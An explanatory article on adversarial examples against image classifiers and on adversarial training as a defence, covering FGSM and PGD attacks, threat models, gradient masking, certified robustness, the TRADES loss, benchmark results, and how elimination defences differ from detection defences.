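# Adversarial training as a defence, and its relation to elimination and detection defences

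## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what would count as a defence?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resist inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. The altered input is an adversarial example, and the alteration, written δ, is a perturbation. The attacker replaces an original input x with x + δ. Perturbations are usually small, and in images they can be too small for a person to notice. A network that labels photographs very accurately may give a wrong label, with high confidence, to an altered photograph that looks identical to the original. Adversarial training trains the model on such examples with their correct labels. Other defences work differently, and comparing them requires knowing how attackers find perturbations and how researchers decide that a defence has worked.

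Adversarial perturbations are older than deep networks. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace them back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. They only added keywords, because removing content tends to break a PDF, and five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked with images. They found a barely visible perturbation that produced a wrong label for every network and image they tested, and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled a series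 of the altered images "ostrich".

### How an attacker finds a harmful change

An image classifier takes a picture x as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel if it is colour. It passes them through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights θ, learned in training, and outputs a score, or logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the model's error, and is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

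An attacker can use the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gives one number for every pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. If the attacker changes enough pixel values in the directions that increase the loss, another class scores higher than the correct one.

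Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet contains photographs at ordinary resolution in 1,000 classes.

The attacker's choice of direction for the change matters a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues compared their adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST. Noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

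### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs little more than addition. Take a linear model, whose score is w·x: multiply each input coordinate by its weight and sum the results. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Suppose the attacker may change every coordinate by at most ε. The best plan is to raise each coordinate by ε where its weight is positive and to lower it by ε where its weight is negative. No contribution then cancels any other, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

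w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 coordinates, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, changing one coordinate by ε moves the score by only 0.001. An attacker who changes every coordinate in the direction that raises the score moves it by 1. If the model answers "yes" above zero and "no" below, an input that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each direction were chosen by coin flip, the typical shift would be about 0.03. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so with 10,000 it would be 10, even though no coordinate moves by more than 0.1.

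The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats a network's loss as if it were linear near the original input and takes a single step, to x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). This moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The method is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

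The arithmetic holds for linear models, but it is much less clear whether it explains what happens in deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. If the linear explanation is right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the path in the FGSM direction is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. This is fairly strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues first stated it, though it does not make FGSM any less effective as an attack.

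There are rival explanations for why adversarial examples exist, though the attacks work whichever is right. Szegedy and colleagues thought the examples occupied rare pockets of the input space that random sampling would almost never hit. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites later work that found them in dense regions, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets. Another explanation is that they arise from features of the data that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

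If the loss curves along the way, the gradient computed at the start soon becomes inaccurate, so the attacker has a reason to take several steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the result back whenever it has moved further than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run PGD repeatedly from random starting points within the permitted range, so that the outcome does not depend on one unlucky start.

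### What the attacker may do

No model can withstand an attacker who can do anything. If the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a model that works correctly will label it "dog". A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know and what they can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, most claims about a defence are either impossible to refute or trivially false.

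An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label. Sometimes only one kind of error matters to the attacker. For example, a malware writer gains when a detector labels the malware harmless, but not when it labels a harmless program malicious.

A threat model usually limits the distance between the original image and the attacker's altered version. The largest distance it permits is the perturbation budget, ε. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

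Budgets are written as fractions such as 8/255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that an ℓ2 distance of 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

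Researchers set these budgets low enough that the true label should stay the same. But the distances only roughly reflect what people notice, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that none of them matches human perception perfectly. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a very large ℓ∞ distance, though the viewer sees the same photograph. Carlini and colleagues accept that real attackers need not keep to these limits, but argue that a model which fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That seems right, and it makes this kind of robustness a minimum requirement, though a model that meets it may still be unsafe in use.

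Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's design, its weights and the details of the defence, so can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has none of this and at most can send inputs and observe the outputs. Some authors also speak of grey-box attackers, who know what kind of model they face but lack its weights. Secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues built substitutes for their PDF detectors from only 100 samples, and their basic attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial examples for one MNIST model to others with different designs or settings, and the share that caused errors ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the attacker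 knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which only something easy to replace, such as a key, may remain secret.

### How to tell whether a defence works

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so an image counts as misclassified if even one perturbation succeeds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in its comparison, at a budget of 8/255. Of every 1,000 test images, the model classified about 936 correctly when they were unaltered, and the attacks found a successful perturbation for about 183 of those.

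Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on the worst-case perturbation. Random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable even for very small networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. They run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

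A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the model's weakness, which researchers call gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input make this network's output change abruptly, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no useful signal. The harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them with another method.

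Evaluating a defence therefore requires adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and restricted only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though nearly all had come with some adaptive evaluation by their own designers. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen. High robust accuracy against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence for a new defence until someone competent has tried hard to break that particular defence.

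A certified defence offers a proof in place of a failed search: for a given input, no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues shows how such a proof can work. The system adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent class. If that class comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

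R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. For a neural network one can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so in practice the guarantee holds with very high probability, which the user can set.

Certificates are conservative, so robust accuracy lies between the share of images whose correct answers are proven stable and the share that survives attack. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy.

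A defence can be designed to label a perturbed input correctly, so that an altered picture of a cat still comes out as "cat", or to refuse the input because someone has altered it, either by giving no answer or by passing it to a person. These aims need different scoring. If the aim is the right answer, the attacker succeeds with any wrong label. If the system can refuse, the attacker succeeds only when it accepts the input and labels it wrongly. The tester must then also count how often the system refuses unaltered inputs, because a system that refused everything would never mislabel anything. How serious a refusal is depends on the setting. A website can ask a user to upload a photograph again, but a self-driving car that rejects its view of a road sign must still decide what to do at the junction.

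## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training aims for the right label on every perturbed input and has no option to refuse one. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low on the training images as they stand. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has made the worst change the budget permits to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single problem, of a kind that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s:

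min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the part in brackets, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that causes the largest loss on the image x, with the weights held fixed. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that minimise the average of these largest losses.

A low enough worst-case loss on an image would guarantee that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so if the worst-case loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, p always stays above one half. But the true maximum cannot be found in practice, so training uses the worst perturbation that a particular attack finds, and a low loss against a weak attack guarantees nothing.

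### One training step

Mądry and colleagues use PGD as the attack. For CIFAR-10 they use a budget of 8 levels and take seven steps of 2 levels each. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Give every colour value a random starting offset between −8 and +8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image, and move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. If the total offset now exceeds 8 in either direction, clip it back to 8. Do this seven times.
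4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and update the weights.

With α for the size of a step, each pass through the third stage is

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε).

Suppose a colour value is 100 and its random offset is +3, so it starts at 103. If raising the value keeps increasing the loss, it goes to 105, then 107, and then 108, where clipping stops it.

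The program then discards the perturbed images. When the same photographs come up again, the weights have changed, so it attacks them from new random offsets. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within one batch. Finding the perturbations takes seven extra gradient computations per image, which account for most of the computation in training.

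### A worked example

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. The one used here has weights w = (2, −1) and answers +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input is x = (0.6, 0.5) and the correct label y is +1. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the answer is right, and here it is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. The perturbed input is (0.3, 0.8) and its margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the classifier misclassifies it.

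Now take one training step of size 1 with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Working out the gradient shows that the step adds y·x/(1 + e^m) to the weights. On the perturbed input the multiplier 1/(1 + e^m) is about 0.550, so the new weights are

(2, −1) + 0.550 × (0.3, 0.8) ≈ (2.165, −0.560).

The model already gets the clean input right, so the multiplier for that input is only about 0.332, and the new weights are about (2.199, −0.834).

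| | Weights | Clean margin | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1) | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| After a step on the clean input | (2.199, −0.834) | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| After a step on the perturbed input | (2.165, −0.560) | 1.02 | +0.20 |

After the step on the perturbed input, no change within the budget can make the classifier get this input wrong, whereas after the step on the clean input the attacker still just succeeds. The perturbed input had a larger loss and so produced a larger step, which explains part of the difference. The direction of the step also matters, because if the clean step had used the same multiplier of 0.550, the worst-case margin would have reached only about +0.12. The attacker can lower the margin by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. The step on the perturbed input cut that sum from 3 to about 2.73, mostly by shrinking the second weight,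 while the step on the clean input raised the sum slightly.

The example has a single input, so no other input calls for a conflicting weight update. With thousands of images, an update that protects the model against attacks on one image can make it less accurate on another, and accuracy on clean images usually falls.

For a linear model the attack needs no search at all. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to write the loss on the worst perturbation directly:

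ln(1 + exp(−[y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)]))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin, so the penalty's effect fades once the model is confident enough. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, while weight decay with a coefficient of even 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

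### Why follow the gradient at the worst point?

The last stage of the training step treats the perturbation as fixed while it computes how the loss depends on the weights. That looks like a mistake, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights too. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, shows when it is legitimate. If exactly one perturbation δ* gives the largest loss, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

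∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

This is because δ* is already the attacker's best perturbation. After a tiny change in the weights, the attacker could adjust δ* a little, but near a maximum this gains almost nothing, so only the direct effect of the weights on the loss remains. In the worked example, the worst perturbation did not change because both weights kept their signs.

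Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Their loss has kinks, since many units output zero until their input turns positive, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never reach one. PGD may also stop at a perturbation that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall. The update then lowers the loss for that perturbation but may not lower it for a worse one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that, for this reason, the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies on the method working in practice.

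A subtler problem arises when perturbations tie for the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To illustrate the problem with made-up numbers, suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss on the first perturbation falls by 0.5, but the loss on the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step would also raise it, though by a smaller amount.

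Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as finding the best weighted mixture. In the made-up example, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1). A step of 0.1 in the opposite direction lowers both losses by 0.1.

Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but near-ties should be common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, it found perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Even so, PGD training worked in their experiments, steadily reducing the loss on adversarial examples. Latorre and colleagues found that their corrected direction raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks with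 the most common components. They say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for following the gradient at the worst point found therefore rests mainly on experiment, with the theorem as a rough guide.

### From slow attacks to one-step training

Szegedy and colleagues already trained on adversarial examples in 2013. They alternated between training the network and refreshing a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer. But producing each example required a slow optimisation, which limited how much they could experiment.

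FGSM removed that obstacle because it needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, generating new FGSM examples from the current weights throughout training. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this reduced a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. Noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so the network learns little from it.

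Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines, and replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew the budget ε at random for each image, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. Their preferred attack took one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy against this attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

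Training on one-step examples gave almost no protection against an attack that took many smaller steps towards the least likely class. Under this attack, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this did not help. They suspected that their networks were too small.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that when they trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 88.7% of the images altered at 8/255 correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images, even though the attack is meant to lower accuracy. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to change each pixel, and a single step leaves a simple, regular pattern. A network trained on many cat images altered this way can learn to recognise the pattern and classify the image as "cat". In their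 experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because its experiments showed the same effect even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It proposes instead that one-step training makes the loss gradients at the clean and perturbed images point in somewhat opposite directions, so following the clean image's gradient can lower the loss. Both accounts could be partly right, but only the second explains why hiding the label does not always prevent the effect.

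### How a model can look robust without being robust

The second account points to a general weakness of one-step training. The min-max objective is meant to find weights under which no perturbation in the budget causes a high loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) observes that if FGSM supplies the perturbations, a flexible network can also reach a low training loss with weights under which harmful perturbations remain but FGSM fails to find them.

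If an attacker may change a pixel value by up to 8 levels, FGSM computes the slope of the loss at the original value and moves the full 8 levels uphill. Training can shape the loss so that this slope is positive, but the loss is low at +8 and very high at −5. FGSM then moves to +8 every time, and the training loss is low. This is gradient masking, which the defender has caused by accident. Even undefended networks could easily classify one-step examples made against networks trained this way, so the training had made the attack ineffective.

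The table gives accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All three networks have the same design, and the attacker has full access to each.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD fools the FGSM-trained network on every image, yet testing it only with FGSM would suggest that it was almost perfectly robust. The network also does better on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking. When Mądry and colleagues attacked it with FGSM images computed on a separate, undefended network, its accuracy fell to 53.7%, compared with 95.1% when the attacker used the defended network's own gradients. Knowing more should never make an attacker weaker, so this is strong evidence of masking. *Defense Through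 Diverse Directions* (2020) recommends making the same comparison and being suspicious when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* addresses this problem by adding examples made against other networks that are already trained and fixed. Training does not change the gradients of these fixed networks, so it cannot weaken the examples made from them. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the method's purpose as robustness to black-box attacks. The method addresses attackers who work from a substitute model but does not stop those with full access, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. Vivek and Babu (2020) took another approach in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, keeping the one-step attack,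 which needs little compute, and adding penalty terms that discourage masking.

Masking was also widespread outside adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that misled the attacker. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the ways this can happen:

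- The defence can include an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- It can add randomness to the network or the input, so that the gradient differs each time. The attacker can average over many random draws.
- It can pass the input through a long chain of repeated network evaluations, so that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous. The attacker can look for a shortcut that avoids differentiating the whole chain.

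The re-tests also produced a set of warning signs of gradient masking, and other researchers began to treat a defence as having passed if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into a network, and concluded that a defence can show none of the five usual signs and still mask its gradients.

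### Training with PGD

PGD is much more reliable than FGSM because it starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step, so a network gains little by distorting its loss only near the original image. The whole method depends on PGD coming reasonably close to the true maximum loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

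The conjecture has held up only roughly. A rare, much worse perturbation could escape even 100,000 searches. The number of steps also matters. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training but 45.8% against a twenty-step attack, so testing with the training attack overstated its accuracy by about four points. Even 45.8% was far above the undefended network's 3.5%, and the defence worked much better against attackers without access to the network. PGD images made on an undefended copy left its accuracy at 86.0%. Images made on an independently trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, so an attacker does better by training a substitute with the same defence.

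On MNIST, where the budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the robust network kept 89.3% accuracy against Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The network was small enough to inspect, and it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three set pixel values below some threshold to zero. Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, so a threshold removes moderate changes to the dark pixels before they reach the rest of the network. The network learned to do this during training. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholding is evidently only part of what the training achieves, and it would help less with photographs, whose pixels take every value between black and white.

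Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks have to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes of permitted perturbations around the training points, not just the points themselves, which can require a much more intricate boundary. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times as wide raised clean accuracy under PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy against twenty-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that their multi-step training on ImageNet failed because their network was too small. These results fit that suspicion but don't prove it.

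### The TRADES loss

PGD training uses only the perturbed image, and the same loss has to make the model both accurate and stable. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates the two. Its starting point is that a robust error can arise in two ways. Either the model gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right and some perturbation changes the answer. TRADES has one term for each:

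L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two such lists are and equals zero when they match. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The second term penalises any change in the model's probabilities under perturbation and does not involve the label. If a model classifies a cat as "dog" with the same probabilities before and after the attack, the second term is zero, and only the first term pushes it towards "cat".

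Suppose a two-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture of a cat and 0.6 after the worst perturbation. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The second term, which measures how much the prediction changes, is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 before multiplying by β. With β = 6, the total is about 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. With β = 1, the total is about 0.33, and about a third of it comes from the first term. The designer can use β to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, whereas PGD training has no such setting.

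A TRADES training step is much the same as before, except that the attack increases the divergence instead of the loss on the true label. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites later work showing that TRADES, too, masks gradients under some settings.

### The present recipe

The leading robust models on CIFAR-10 still come from this kind of training, with far more data and larger networks. More data matters because robust networks overfit badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a mid-sized network trained with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumps at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the learning rate first drops. It then declines as training continues. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but the improvement stops carrying over to new ones.

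CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use image generators to make more. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a RobustBench table that lists two wide, 70-layer networks from 2023, each trained with 50 million synthetic images. They reached 71.07% and 70.69% robust accuracy, both with about 93% clean accuracy.

Some versions of adversarial training also perturb the weights. After finding the adversarial images, the program shifts the weights by a tiny fraction of their size in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. A model that does well under these shifts is in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Such models tend to lose less robustness between training images and new ones.

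RobustBench compares recipes using AutoAttack, a set of four attacks listed in *Auto-ART*. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and tries to increase the usual loss. APGD-DLR uses a different loss, built from ratios of differences between the scores, so making a model's scores very large is not enough to defeat it. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It does not use gradients, so masking them has no effect on it. AutoAttack's designers ran it on more than 50 published defences and often found that the original figures overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

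A fixed test encourages defences that happen to suit it. RobustBench therefore restricts entry to keep out models that merely disable gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

The best scores in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026 are these. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes.

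| Test and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. When an internal value is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This replacement could also hide gradients, so the last point or two of these scores is somewhat uncertain until adaptive attacks confirm it.

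Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28% at the same perturbation budget, even though the newer figure comes from a harder test. But in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Progress on these benchmarks may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting to them.

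## Why is adversarial training grouped with elimination rather than detection?

Every version of adversarial training, from FGSM examples to the TRADES loss, is meant to produce a network that still gives the right label after an attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) contrasts this approach with a more recent one, in which the defence is designed to detect adversarial examples and decline to classify them.

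### Two conditions for success

Let f(x + δ) be the system's output on a perturbed input, y the correct label, and ⊥ a refusal. Each family has its own condition, which should hold for every perturbation within the budget:

- Elimination: f(x + δ) = y
- Detection: f(x + δ) = y or ⊥

A detection defence must also answer unaltered inputs correctly. The elimination condition already covers them, because δ can be zero.

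| Input | Output | Elimination | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cat | "cat" | Success | Success |
| Altered cat | Refusal | Failure | Success |
| Altered cat | "dog" | Failure | Failure |
| Unaltered cat | Refusal | Failure | False alarm |

A correct label also counts as a success for detection, because an undetected perturbation does no harm if it doesn't change the classifier's answer. So any system that meets the elimination condition also meets the detection condition, but not vice versa. Detection therefore seems easier, though the comparison is more complicated than this suggests.

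Robust classifiers and detectors need different measurements. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, score a robust classifier by how often it answers correctly, both with and without an attack. For a detector, they want the share of attacks it catches, the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and the area under the curve that links these two rates as the detector becomes more or less strict.

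Adversarial training falls under elimination because it trains the network to give perturbed images their original labels rather than to reject them. In the procedure described in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), the attack turns a training pair (x, y) into (x′, y), changing the image but keeping the label. The network also has no output for rejecting an image, since one trained on CIFAR-10 has only the ten classes. The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, but it still pulls the prediction on the perturbed image towards the prediction on the clean one, never towards a rejection.

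### What does an elimination defence eliminate?

Adversarial training eliminates the perturbation's effect on the answer but leaves the perturbation in the input. If an attacker raises a colour value from 100 to 108, the trained network still receives 108. Training has changed its weights so that it gives the same answer for 108 as for 100.

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, similarly define a "rectifier" as something that modifies an adversarial example to restore the model's prediction on the clean version. It need not restore the original pixel values.

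An experiment in *An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects* (Wang, Wang and Yin, 2019) shows that a perturbation's effect can be eliminated without removing the perturbation. The experiment used images that an iterated version of FGSM had altered so that Inception v3 misclassified them. At the smaller of two perturbation budgets, flipping the images left to right restored the correct label for 76.69% of them. The flip moves the attacker's changes to the opposite side of the picture but leaves them at full size. In the linear model, the perturbation's effect is w·δ, and after a flip each part of δ is multiplied by a different weight, so the contributions no longer add up as the attacker planned. Photographs usually remain recognisable after a flip because they still show the same object.

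However, the attack in this test did not account for the flip. An attacker who knew about it could compute the perturbation on the mirrored image and then mirror the result back, which would make the defence ineffective.

### The names that surveys use

"Elimination" is a descriptive label for a family of defences that has no agreed name, though the title of Wang and colleagues' paper comes close. Akhtar and Mian call a method a "complete defence" if it aims to let the network perform its original task on adversarial examples, and "detection only" if it only flags them so that the system can reject them. Miller and colleagues use the terms "robust classification" and "anomaly detection". Both pairs of terms divide defences in nearly the same way as the two success conditions.

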